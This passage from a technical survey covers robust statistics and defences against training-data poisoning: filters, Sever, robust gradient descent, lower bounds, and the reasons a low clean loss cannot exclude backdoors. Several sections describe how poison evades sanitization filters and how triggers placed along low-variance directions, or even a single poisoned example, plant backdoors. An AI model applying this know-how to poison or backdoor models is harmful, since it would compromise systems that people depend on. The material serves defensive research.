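The mean bound for data with bounded variance requires more samples when there is less poison. It needs n to be at least about d/ε, so the number of poisoned points, εn, must be at least about the number of coordinates, d. Suppose 250 of 10 million points are poisoned and d is 10,000. The theorem would then require 400 million points, forty times as many as there are. A developer can still use it with a larger ε, because a bound that allows for more poison also covers less. The smallest value that works is about d/n, or 0.1%, and the resulting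 error of 0.03σ is about the same as the sampling error. The theorem therefore shows that 250 poisoned points do little more harm to the estimated mean than chance does, but not that the filter finds or removes those points.

### What no estimator can do, and what fast ones can't

Some error is unavoidable even with unlimited data and computing time. Two Gaussians whose means are about ε apart overlap almost completely, so an attacker can add an ε share of points to each and make the two mixtures identical. No algorithm can then determine which mean was the true one. Every estimator of a Gaussian mean therefore has an error of order ε in the worst case, even under Huber's model, where the attacker can only add points.

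Heavier tails make the error worse. Suppose 99% of clean values are 0 and 1% are 10, so that the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can replace every 10 with a 0. The result looks the same as clean data in which every value is 0, so any estimate of the mean must be off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. This is why the error for data with bounded variance can't fall below order σ√ε. An attacker can also plant 10s among the zeros, and a filter can't tell them from rare but genuine ones.

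The filter's error is within a constant factor of these limits for data with bounded variance. For Gaussian data with known covariance, it is larger by a factor of only √log(1/ε), which is about 2 at 1% contamination. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives evidence that no fast algorithm can remove this factor under the stronger contamination models. The evidence covers statistical-query algorithms, which can't access individual samples, only approximate averages of chosen functions over the data. The filter and most other known methods can work within this restriction.

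In their proof, the attacker hides the contamination in one unknown direction. The data are exactly Gaussian in every other direction. Along the hidden one, the attacker makes the mean, variance and several higher moments match those of a standard Gaussian, although the true mean is different. The data look almost exactly Gaussian along a randomly chosen direction, so an algorithm must either compute very high moments, which takes very many queries, or search exponentially many directions. The same argument shows that ε log(1/ε) is the best error polynomial-time statistical-query algorithms can achieve for covariance.

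These lower bounds apply to one class of algorithms, so a method outside the class could in principle do better. They also depend on the attacker being able to delete clean points. Under Huber's model, a polynomial-time algorithm does reach error O(ε) for the mean of a Gaussian with known covariance.

The loss is larger when the developer doesn't know the clean covariance. Suppose the clean variance along some direction is 0.5, but the developer knows only that it is at most 1. An attacker can put 1% of the data 7 units out, which raises the variance to 0.98 and moves the mean by 0.07. Because the variance is still below 1, checking it won't reveal the attack. In general, an attacker can move the mean by about √ε in this way, even if the clean data have light tails that would allow an error close to ε if the developer knew the covariance. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the two errors are about 0.001 and 0.000004.

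For Gaussian data, the developer can avoid the problem by robustly estimating the covariance first, provided there are about d²/ε² samples. For general sub-Gaussian data with unknown covariance, the best efficient guarantee until 2024 was an error of order √ε, the same as for data with merely bounded variance. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, used higher moments to reduce the error to order ε^(1−1/k) for any fixed k. To show that a moment is small in every direction at once, their method writes a certain polynomial as a sum of squares, which proves that the polynomial is never negative. A computer can search for such proofs, and they proved that one exists for every sub-Gaussian distribution.

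However, the method's sample size and running time are powers of d whose exponents grow with k, and several kinds of lower bound suggest that this is unavoidable. The method is therefore mostly of theoretical interest for high-dimensional data. The faster methods that Oliveira and colleagues analyse, which reweight points step by step, still have an error of order √ε when the covariance is unknown.

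In two other problems, fast algorithms seem to need more data than slow ones. One is estimating the variance along every direction to within, say, 10%. About d samples are enough for this in principle, while the relative measure of covariance error needs about d² even without poison. But Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed that efficient statistical-query algorithms need nearly d² samples to estimate these variances when there is poison. With 10,000 dimensions, that raises the requirement from tens of thousands of samples to roughly a hundred million.

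The other problem concerns sparse means, in which only k of the d coordinates are nonzero. For a fixed accuracy, slow estimators need about k log d samples, and efficient ones seem to need about k² log d. *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2019) presents an efficient filter that needs about k² log d. This is still far fewer samples than an ordinary filter needs when k is much smaller than √d, but the developer must have reason to believe that the mean is sparse.

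### Speed and memory

One pass of the filter takes time roughly proportional to nd, the size of the dataset, because numerical methods can find the top eigenvector without writing out the whole covariance matrix. The filter usually needs few passes. In the worst case, an attacker spreads the poison over many perpendicular directions. Each pass deals with only one direction, so the filter may need about d passes, for a total time proportional to nd². Later algorithms work on many directions at once and, whatever the attacker does, are no slower than taking the plain average, apart from logarithmic factors.

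Memory is a separate obstacle, because a large training run reads its data as a stream and earlier robust estimators needed the entire dataset in memory. All earlier estimators whose error did not depend on the dimension d needed memory of at least order d². *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gave the first efficient estimators that read the data once and use memory close to d, the space needed to hold a single sample.

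An ordinary filter uses the same points repeatedly, so it can't run when those points aren't stored. The streaming version stores a compact description of the filters it has built so far and applies them to each new point as it arrives. This works because fresh samples from the same source are statistically equivalent to the old ones, but it requires assuming a somewhat weaker attacker, who fixes a corrupted distribution in advance and can't tamper with individual samples after seeing them.

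The streaming estimators have the same error rates as the ordinary filter but need more data. For the mean, they need about d²/ε samples instead of d/ε when the variance is bounded, and d²/ε² instead of d/ε² for sub-Gaussian data with known covariance. With 10,000 dimensions and 1% contamination, the bounded-variance case takes at least 10 billion samples instead of a million. Estimating the covariance of a Gaussian takes about d⁴/ε² samples, or 10²⁰ in the same example, and memory of order d².

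### How the filter performed in experiments

The theorems give guarantees only up to constant factors, so a method with good rates can still be useless at realistic sizes. The 2017 experiments in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* were the first real test. In each dataset, 90% of the points came from a Gaussian with covariance I in 100 to 400 dimensions, and the other 10% came from noise distributions designed to be hard to detect. Each dataset had 10d/ε² points, or between 100,000 and 400,000. The benchmark was the average of the clean points alone, which is roughly the best one could do after identifying every bad point.

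The filter's error was almost identical to the benchmark at every dimension tested. The plain mean, pruning, the geometric median and a method based on random subsamples all got worse as the dimension grew. The algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala came much closer to the benchmark, but its error was still larger than the filter's.

Memory limited the covariance experiments to 100 dimensions because the filter uses fourth moments. At 5% contamination, the filter's error exceeded the benchmark by about 0.0001 in the higher dimensions, while the algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala exceeded it by 0.1 to 2. The largest of these datasets had 20,000 points, far fewer than the 4 million implied by d²/ε².

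Some of this success came from tuning. A direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its thresholds were too conservative. The researchers replaced them with a search that adjusts the threshold until the filter discards between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected share of bad points. This worked well against the noise they tried, but their proofs do not cover the adjusted thresholds, and none of the noise was designed to exploit them.

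They also tested the filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. An earlier study had found that plotting these people along the two directions of largest variance produces a rough map of Europe. A small amount of added noise destroyed the map, and pruning did not restore it. The filter recovered most of the map but also removed real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The sample was mostly Western European and included only four people from Turkey, so they looked like outliers. This is an example of the ambiguity between rare and planted values, which matters for training data because a rare language or subject may resemble poison.

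Anderson and Phillips tested mean estimators with less data than the theorems require. With 500 points in 500 dimensions and 10% contamination, the standard filter had an error of 13.49, compared with 2.47 for the plain mean. The filter deletes points until the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance falls below a threshold, which is about 1.7 at 10% contamination. But with as many dimensions as points, chance alone raises that eigenvalue to about 4 in clean data, so the filter kept deleting good points.

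Adding a term of size √(d/n) to the threshold reduced the error to 1.07, close to the roughly 1.05 that the clean points alone would give. A similar correction reduced another algorithm's error from 20.81 to 1.04. The higher threshold lets an attacker shift the estimate further, but at this sample size the mean is inaccurate even without poison. Anderson and Phillips also found that the best methods didn't depend much on knowing the exact contamination fraction, as long as the developer didn't underestimate it by much.

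None of the methods beat the plain mean when the attacker only deleted points. This agrees with the theory, since deletion leaves no bad points to filter out. But deletion alone can move the mean of Gaussian data by only slightly more than order ε.

The corrected filter took 0.2 seconds on the 500 points, about a thousand times as long as computing the plain average. A method based on semidefinite programming, a form of optimization that is efficient in theory, took almost 20 minutes.

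### When most of the data are bad

All of these guarantees require the clean points to be a majority, and Oliveira and colleagues' analysis of reweighting methods requires ε to be below one third. If only a fraction α of the data is clean, with α below one half, an attacker can create other clusters that look just like the clean one, and no algorithm can identify the genuine one. List-decodable estimation instead returns a list of about 1/α candidate means, at least one of which is close to the true mean. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a filter that splits the data whenever it can't determine which side to discard, so that at least one of the resulting subsets keeps most of the clean points. The best possible error is of order √log(1/α) for Gaussian data with covariance I, and of order 1/√α for data with variance at most 1 in every direction. To choose from the list, the developer needs outside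 information, such as a few examples from a trusted source.

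## How does robust estimation become robust training?

For a model with parameters θ, the expected loss on clean data, L(θ), is an average over examples, so its gradient is an average too:

∇L(θ) = E[∇ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Estimating ∇L(θ) from the gradients of partly poisoned training examples is therefore the mean-estimation problem of the previous section, with one coordinate per parameter. In 2018 two groups independently used this fact to make training robust. One estimated the gradient robustly at every training step, while the other trained normally and examined the gradients only after convergence.

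### Robust averaging at every step

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, replaced the average gradient in gradient descent with a robust estimate. Their algorithm splits the data into as many batches as there will be steps. Each step then has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of every example in an unused batch.
2. Estimate the mean of those gradients robustly.
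3. Move the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. If they leave the permitted region, return them to its nearest point.

Previously unused batches simplify the proof because the current parameters don't depend on their data. The researchers expect their method to work without them. To estimate the mean, they used the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala, which discards gross outliers and then separates low-variance directions from high-variance ones. Poison can't have moved the mean far along a low-variance direction, so the plain average is good enough there. It repeats this process on the high-variance half until one direction is left.

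Each estimate is still slightly wrong, and over a long run the errors could build up. Whether they do depends on the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if it never curves downwards, which makes every local minimum a global one. It is strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Let θ* be the best parameters, and suppose that each gradient estimate is off by at most α‖θ − θ*‖ + β. Prasad and colleagues proved that if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and α is small enough, the parameters after t steps satisfy

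‖θᵗ − θ*‖ ≤ κᵗ‖θ⁰ − θ*‖ + β/(1 − κ)

for some κ below 1. Each step shrinks the old error by the factor κ before it adds a new one. With κ = 0.5, β = 0.01 and a start 10 units away, the parameters are within 0.03 of the best ones after ten steps. Later steps bring that limit down to 0.02 but no further.

For linear regression with unlimited data, the final error is of order √(ε log d), where ε is the contamination fraction and d is the number of parameters. The contamination fraction must also stay below a limit proportional to (λ_min/λ_max)²/log d, where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest variances of the inputs along any direction. If the largest variance is 100 times the smallest, the limit is 10,000 times lower than for inputs that vary equally in every direction. The loss is nearly flat along a direction where the inputs barely vary, so a small error in the gradient can move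 the minimum a long way.

In simulated regression data with 10% outliers, the error of the competing methods grew with the dimension d, while that of robust gradient descent did not. The researchers also reconstructed photographs of 38 people's faces after covering up to 28% of each image with square patches. Robust gradient descent had an average pixel error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.21 for ordinary least squares and 0.13 for the best competing robust method. Even the uncovered photographs gave an error of 0.05. These tests are weak evidence about deliberate poisoning, because the patches were placed at random and the simulated outliers had inputs spread d times as widely as the clean ones.

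### Training first and filtering afterwards

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, found that when they filtered repeatedly during training, few of the passes removed anything. A filtering pass also costs more than an ordinary training step. Their algorithm, Sever, therefore filters only when training has converged:

1. Train on the remaining examples until their average gradient is close to zero.
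2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction v along which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component along v.
5. If the total score is small, stop and keep the model. Otherwise, remove examples with high scores and return to step 1.

The method works because the gradients of all the examples, poison included, average to zero at the end of step 1. If the clean gradients alone don't average to zero, the poisoned ones must cancel them. With 1% poison, the average poisoned gradient must then be 99 times as large as the average clean one and point the opposite way. Gradients that large add a lot of variance along that direction. So if no direction has excess variance, the clean gradients must nearly average to zero on their own.

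Sever's main theorem holds under the strong contamination model and makes two assumptions about the clean examples. Both must hold at every permitted θ, for some number σ:

- The variance of their gradients is at most σ² in every direction.
- Their average gradient differs from the true ∇L(θ) by at most σ√ε.

Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns an approximate critical point of the clean loss, where no small move lowers the loss quickly. The steepest downhill slope there is at most γ + O(σ√ε), where γ is the slope that remains on the training data after ordinary training. The bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

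The number of examples has to grow with d instead. To satisfy the second assumption, Sever needs about d/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on how smooth the loss is. Robustly estimating the mean of data with bounded variance takes about as many. The published proof also covers contamination ε only up to about 3%, because the filter may remove up to 11ε of the data and two-thirds of the data must remain.

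For a convex loss, a small slope implies a nearly minimal loss, since the loss can fall by at most the slope times the distance to the minimum. If the permitted region has radius r, the excess loss is O((σ√ε + γ)r). If the loss is also strongly convex, with curvature at least ξ, the excess is O((σ²ε + γ²)/ξ), where the first term is proportional to ε rather than √ε. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) similarly shows that robust gradient estimation limits the excess loss if deleting a small share of the clean examples can't shift their average gradient much at any θ. The paper adds that this approach to robust regression isn't necessarily optimal.

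Neural network losses aren't convex, so the theorem guarantees only an approximate critical point. That point could be a good solution, a poor local minimum or a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. A network has many such points, and the theorem doesn't limit the attacker's influence over which one training reaches. One of them may be a backdoored network that performs well on clean data.

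The general theorem can give weak bounds even for simple models. For two standard losses used to train linear classifiers, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a bound on excess loss of order ε^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. At 1% contamination, ε^(1/4) is about 0.3. For linear regression, they proved an error bound of order √ε, but the proof assumes a sample size of order d⁵/ε².

### How poison gets past simpler filters

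Before Sever, the usual defence was to discard examples that individually looked odd and train on the rest. Steinhardt and colleagues derived the average-loss limits described earlier for these defences. They studied support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yθ·x), where y is +1 or −1. This loss is zero when the model classifies an example correctly by a margin of at least 1.

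Their derivation starts from the fact that, with enough data, the loss on new clean examples is close to the loss on the clean training examples. Adding the poison's losses can only increase the total, because no loss is negative. The defender's model minimizes that total, so its total is no higher than that of any other model θ trained or chosen by any means. The test loss is therefore at most approximately

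(1/n) Σ_clean ℓ(θ; x, y) + ε · max_F ℓ(θ; x, y)

where F is the set of points that the outlier filter lets through. Every choice of θ gives a valid limit, so an algorithm can search for the θ that gives the lowest one. The worst permitted points that it finds during the search also form an attack, which shows how close the limit is to the truth.

The certificate assumes that removing clean outliers has little effect. It also requires a convex loss, since an attacker could otherwise steer training into a bad local minimum. The defender has to compute it from clean data, so they can use it to compare defences in advance but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

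The filter in these experiments removed points that were too far from their class's centre, either in total or along the line between the two centres. When the defence knew the true centres, it protected both the handwritten-digit task described earlier and Dogfish, which involves telling dogs from fish, with a certified limit of 10%. No attack the researchers tried raised the error on either task above 4%, even with 30% poison. When the defence computed the centres from poisoned data, both tasks remained safe with up to 5% poison, but at 30% the error on Dogfish rose to 22%.

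On the IMDB film reviews, 3% poison nearly doubled the error even though the filter used the true class centres. The dataset has 25,000 reviews but 89,527 distinct words. The many irrelevant words put clean reviews far from their class's centre, so a distance filter that keeps those reviews must also accept poisoned ones far from the centre.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to evade five filters at once. The attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, and could add up to 3% poisoned data. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class.

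| Filter | Which points it removes | Why the poison escapes |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from their class's centre | It stays within the permitted distance |
| Slab | Those far from the centre along the line between the classes | It stays within the permitted distance |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | It is concentrated, so the model has reason to fit it |
| SVD | Those with a large part outside the data's main directions | It is concentrated, so it can become part of a main direction |
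| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Its points are close together |

The attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on spam from the Enron email collection and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews, whichever filter the defender used. Older attacks, designed without a defence in mind, failed against the same filters. An attacker loses little by concentrating the poison in a few distinct points. For two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct poisoned points, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set could, as long as the set of permitted points is fixed and convex.

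One of the attacks raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but barely affected the digit task, in line with the earlier certificates. Stronger regularization, a penalty on large parameters, was not a reliable defence. It limits the influence of any single example, but it can also make it harder for the model to fit a small group of poisoned points without changing its other predictions.

Sever was not among the five filters. Like Sever, the SVD filter uses the main directions of variation, but it treats points along those directions as normal and removes points outside them. A tight cluster of poisoned points can therefore escape removal by creating a main direction. Sever instead removes the points that stand out along the main direction of the gradients, so clustering tends to make poison easier to detect, provided that the poisoned examples have large gradients.

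### How Sever performed

Diakonikolas and colleagues used the attack method of Koh and colleagues to test Sever on the Enron emails. They generated 96 attacks for each amount of poison and compared the defences by their worst results. With 1% poison, Sever's error never exceeded 7.34%, while the other defences' worst errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. A classifier trained on the clean emails had an error of 3%.

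With 3% poison, Sever's worst error was 13.53%. The error stayed below 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks examined more closely and was much higher on the other six. In those six, the model initially classified some of the poisoned points correctly, so they had zero hinge loss and zero gradient. They acquired large gradients only after Sever removed the poison it could detect, which changed the model. The experiments had used two rounds of filtering, and a third reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks.

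The researchers made that repair after seeing the attacks, and a developer facing unknown poison wouldn't know how many rounds to run. The tested version also differed from the one in the theorem. It removed a fixed share of examples in each of a fixed number of rounds, and set that share using the true contamination fraction. The dataset was also too small for the guarantee. There were 4,137 training emails for 5,116 parameters, whereas d/ε at 1% contamination is about half a million. The spam results are therefore experimental evidence that Sever works better than simpler filters, but they don't prove that a better attack couldn't defeat it.

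The second task was to predict the activity of potential drugs from 410 features, using 3,084 training examples. The researchers designed outliers that pushed a linear model towards always predicting zero. With 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 without outliers. Most of the simpler filters did worse than no filter because they removed mostly good data, which left outliers as a larger share of the training set. Outliers tuned against Sever still caused only a small error.

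The regression theorem doesn't explain this success either, because with 410 features and 10% contamination, d⁵/ε² is about 10¹⁵. When little poison was added, every method had lower error than the model trained without poison, apparently because the original data contained a few natural outliers that every method removed.

### Poison that resembles clean data

In these experiments, a small amount of poisoned data had to do a lot of damage, which tends to make it easy to detect. An attacker who controls more of the data can make each poisoned example less extreme. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this on Sever and several other defences in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026). They consider this level of control realistic for data from networked sensors, since one security flaw may give an attacker control of many identical devices.

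Their attack maximizes a weighted difference between the damage to the model and a measure of how detectable the poison is. Raising the weight on stealth brings the poisoned points closer to the clean ones. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, so the attack isn't tailored to Sever. They tested it on linear models for four tasks, including predicting loan interest rates and house prices, and on neural networks with two small hidden layers for two of those tasks. They varied the share of poison from 0% to 45%.

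On the linear models, Sever and two other defences, TRIM and Proda, generally did well when there was little poison and worse when there was a lot. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences left the model less accurate than no defence would have. Results for the neural networks were similar, though on the loan data the defences did worse overall than they had with linear models. The study reports Sever's results as curves without stating exact errors.

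Part of the harm came from the removal rate. Because the researchers tested up to 45% poison, they set the defences that need a fixed removal rate to discard 40% of the data, however much was actually poisoned. The stealthiest attacks also did the least damage to an unprotected model, so a defence could easily lose more accuracy than it saved. The experiments show that Sever is a poor choice under these conditions, but they don't contradict its theorem, because its proof covers only roughly 3% poison, far less than 45%.

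Plentiful poison is hard to filter because it can move the average substantially without raising the variance. Suppose clean gradients have a variance of 1 along some direction, and 30% of the data is poison concentrated one standard deviation from the clean mean. The average moves by 0.3. The variance along that direction becomes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 1² = 0.91, which is lower than in clean data, so a filter triggered by high variance would not remove the poison. At 0.1% contamination, poison at the same distance would move the average by only 0.001.

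Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence, BayesClean, that doesn't need a preset removal rate. It estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and rejects examples whose answers lie too far outside the expected range. It outperformed most of the other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, but it has no worst-case guarantee comparable to Sever's.

### What can be proved about classifiers and small networks

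Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable whatever the algorithm. Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed this in 1993 for malicious noise, in which each training example has a probability η of coming from an adversary. Suppose one particular input makes up a share p of the clean data, and the other examples give no clue to its label. The adversary can spend its whole share on copies of that input with the wrong label. If η = (1 − η)p, both labels appear equally often, and no learner can tell which is right. The resulting error can be as high as

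p = η/(1 − η)

or about 1% when η is 1%. Under the strong contamination model, the adversary can do twice as well. It waits for the clean sample and changes the labels on half the copies of an input that makes up 2η of the data. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an error below 2η in general.

These floors are much lower than the errors Koh and colleagues caused with 3% poison, so better algorithms could in principle recover much of the lost accuracy. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get arbitrarily close to 2η for a large family of classifiers, namely any type that a low-degree polynomial can approximate well on the clean inputs.

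The algorithm extends the filter from variances to polynomials. It searches for a low-degree polynomial whose average over the training inputs is too high for clean data, removes the inputs where that polynomial is largest, and repeats. It then fits a polynomial to the labels of the remaining examples and uses it to classify new inputs. Without the filtering, a single distant input could ruin the fit, since a polynomial can take very large values far from the centre. Some poison may survive, but the filter keeps it from distorting the fit much.

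The result covers some small neural networks. For example, an intersection of k halfspaces is a network with one hidden layer of k on-off units that outputs yes only if all are on. For inputs with d coordinates and a fixed accuracy, the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues learns it in time d^(O(log k)), which matches the best known bound for an adversary that corrupts only labels. Doubling the number of hidden units adds a constant to the exponent. For deeper networks of logic gates, the exponent is log d raised to a power that grows with the number of layers.

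These theorems don't cover how such networks behave when trained by gradient descent, because the algorithm fits a polynomial instead. They also assume that the clean inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that the clean labels contain no errors. Assumptions about the distribution are hard to avoid, since there is strong evidence that learning even a linear classifier from noisy data is computationally intractable without them.

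Klivans and colleagues also consider an attacker who can only add examples, but can add enough to make up more than half the training set. Let Q be the size of the whole set divided by the number of clean examples, and let opt be the lowest error that any classifier of the chosen type has on the whole set, poison included. For a somewhat narrower family of classifiers, their algorithm's error on clean data is at most Q · opt plus an arbitrarily small amount. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below half of Q · opt.

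This bound depends on how much the poison conflicts with the clean data. If the attacker adds a copy of every clean example with the opposite label, then Q is 2 and every classifier is wrong on half the set, so the bound is 100%. If one classifier of the chosen type fits both the clean data and the poison, opt is zero and the error on clean data can be close to zero, however much poison there is. Backdoor poison is often easy to fit along with the clean data, because the trigger separates it from the clean examples.

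## Why does low average loss not rule out a backdoor?

Clean inputs may hardly ever contain a backdoor's trigger. Let p be the probability that one contains it by chance. Take any classifier f, and let g be a classifier that gives the same answers as f except on triggered inputs, where it gives the attacker's answer. The two disagree on at most a share p of clean inputs, so their error rates on clean data satisfy

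L(g) ≤ L(f) + p

Under an average-loss guarantee, the trained model's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most some amount, called the slack. If f has the lowest possible error and the slack is at least p, the backdoored classifier g also meets the guarantee. For a loss that can exceed 1, such as the one used to train language models, the same argument holds if the slack is at least p times the largest increase in loss on a triggered input.

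In theorems on robust training, the slack is often of order ε or √ε. In the largest experiment with the gibberish backdoor, ε was about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. A slack of ε would allow a backdoor whose trigger occurs in one in 625,000 clean inputs, and a slack of √ε would allow one whose trigger occurs in about one in 800. If the attacker picks a string that never occurs in clean text, p is zero, and even a guarantee with no slack does not rule out the backdoor.

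*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor in much the same way, as any procedure by which an adversary chooses among the many functions whose average loss is below a given threshold. In its example, a tax authority buys a model that recognizes fraudulent filings with 90% accuracy. The vendor could make the model approve every filing from a secret list of people, and its accuracy on random filings would hardly change.

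The inequality shows only that a backdoored model can meet the guarantee. A robust algorithm might still return f if the clean data and the type of model rule out g. Linear regression is simple enough that we can work out when this happens.

### A trigger in linear regression

Suppose the correct answer is y = w*·x plus noise of variance σ², where the clean inputs x have mean zero and covariance Σ. If training produces the weights ŵ, their expected squared error exceeds that of w* by

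(ŵ − w*)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w*)

An error in the weights therefore adds to the excess loss in proportion to how much clean inputs vary along the direction of the error. Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that keeps this excess loss to order σ²ε under the strong contamination model, for inputs with well-behaved fourth moments. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on that order if the noise may depend on the inputs.

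Now let the trigger add a vector v of length one to the input, where v is an eigenvector of Σ and the clean variance along it is λ. The excess loss is at least λ(v·(ŵ − w*))². Ignoring constants, the guarantee therefore implies

|v·(ŵ − w*)| ≤ σ√(ε/λ)

The left side is the extra error that the trigger can cause in a prediction.

| Clean variance λ along the trigger | Bound at ε = 1% | Bound at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
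|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1σ | 0.001σ |
| 10⁻² | σ | 0.01σ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100σ | σ |
| 0 | None | None |

With λ = 10⁻⁶ and 1% contamination, the trigger could shift a prediction by 100 noise standard deviations while raising the average loss by only about 1%. Reducing contamination helps if λ is positive but not if it is zero.

A better estimator doesn't change this pattern. For Gaussian inputs with unknown covariance, *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) describes a polynomial-time algorithm with an error of order σε log(1/ε). At 1% contamination, this lowers the bound from 0.1σ to about 0.05σ for λ = 1 and from 100σ to about 46σ for λ = 10⁻⁶, but it still gives no bound for λ = 0.

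No estimator can avoid the dependence on λ in the worst case. Cherapanamjeri, Aras and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time*, show that every estimator's weights can be off by at least order σ√(κε), where κ is the largest clean variance divided by the smallest. If the largest variance is 1 and the smallest is λ, this equals σ√(ε/λ). The error depends on λ because the size of a weight depends on the units of its input. Dividing an input coordinate by 1,000 makes its correct weight 1,000 times larger, and any unavoidable uncertainty about the weight grows by the same factor.

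The paper's own algorithm runs in nearly linear time and has an error of order σκ√ε, but the proof requires the poisoned fraction ε to be below a constant divided by κ². With κ = 10⁶, fewer than one example in a trillion could be poisoned.

### When clean data cover every direction

If the clean variance is at least 1 in every direction, the same guarantee keeps the whole weight vector within about 0.1σ of its true value at 1% contamination. Accurate parameters then also protect predictions on triggered inputs, even though the proof does not involve triggers.

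A trigger of length t can add an error of up to 0.1σt, so the protection weakens as the trigger gets longer. With 10,000 coordinates, each of variance 1, a typical clean input has length 100. Clean inputs almost never line up with the error in the weights, so their predictions are off by only about 0.1σ. An attacker who could add a trigger of length 100 in the direction of the weight error would shift the prediction by 10σ.

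Goldwasser and colleagues show that good coverage can even make it possible to neutralize a backdoor in a finished model without finding it. They assume that the correct answers are close to a linear function and that clean inputs are spread evenly over a known convex region. To get a prediction for an input x*, which the attacker may have chosen, their method does the following:

1. Draw two random points on a line through x*, in such a way that each point on its own is distributed like a clean input.
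2. Query the model at both points. Since the model is accurate on nearly all clean inputs, both answers are probably good.
3. Extend the straight line through the two answers to x*.
4. Repeat several times and take the median.

The method never queries the model at x*, so the backdoor has little chance to act, but extrapolation magnifies small errors. In d dimensions, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20d) on nearly all inputs for the method to be accurate to within δ on every input. With 10,000 dimensions, the error grows by a factor of 200,000. If the noise in the correct answers isn't malicious, a refined version reduces this factor to about d^0.9, or roughly 4,000 before constants. For polynomials of degree k, the factor is of order (dk²)^k, which is already more than a billion for k = 2 in 10,000 dimensions. The method doesn't carry over to language models, because natural text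 isn't spread evenly over a convex region and a language model's correct output isn't close to a low-degree polynomial of its input.

### Directions that clean data never use

Models with more parameters than their data can determine lack this coverage. The film-review dataset has one direction for each of its 89,527 words but only 25,000 training reviews, so there are at least 64,527 directions along which the training data don't vary. The clean reviews don't constrain a linear model's weights in those directions, so a few poisoned examples can set them.

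Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor with high probability. The attacker doesn't need to know any individual training example, only general facts such as the size of the dataset, a limit on the length of the inputs and the training settings. If clean inputs have no component along the poisoned direction, the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same outputs on them as a model trained without poison, so measuring clean loss can't distinguish the two.

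They tested the attack on image, text and tabular datasets and report 100% success rates with no observable loss of clean accuracy. They didn't test whether a filter would catch the poisoned example. When clean data do vary slightly along the chosen direction, the length their proof requires for the poisoned example grows with the size of the dataset, so the example might be conspicuous.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for attackers with a larger share of the data in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026). They analyse linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes when the number of coordinates is comparable to the number of examples. They prove that, for the squared loss and triggers unrelated to the difference between the classes, a trigger of a given length has the most influence along the direction in which clean data vary least. They found the same pattern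 in experiments with ResNet-18, a neural network, trained on two classes of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset with 5% poison. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) likewise concludes that the best trigger direction is the one along which the density of clean data falls off fastest.

Flynn and colleagues also found that clean accuracy rises as the trigger in the training data gets stronger. A strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to separate, so fitting them interferes less with the clean task. But if the training trigger is very strong, the model needs only a small weight on the trigger direction to fit the poison, and a weaker trigger at test time then has little effect. The attack therefore works best at an intermediate training strength. Strengthening the trigger beyond that point still raises clean accuracy but makes the backdoor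 less effective. Up to that point, a stronger trigger improves both, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to whether a backdoor is present.

### Spare capacity

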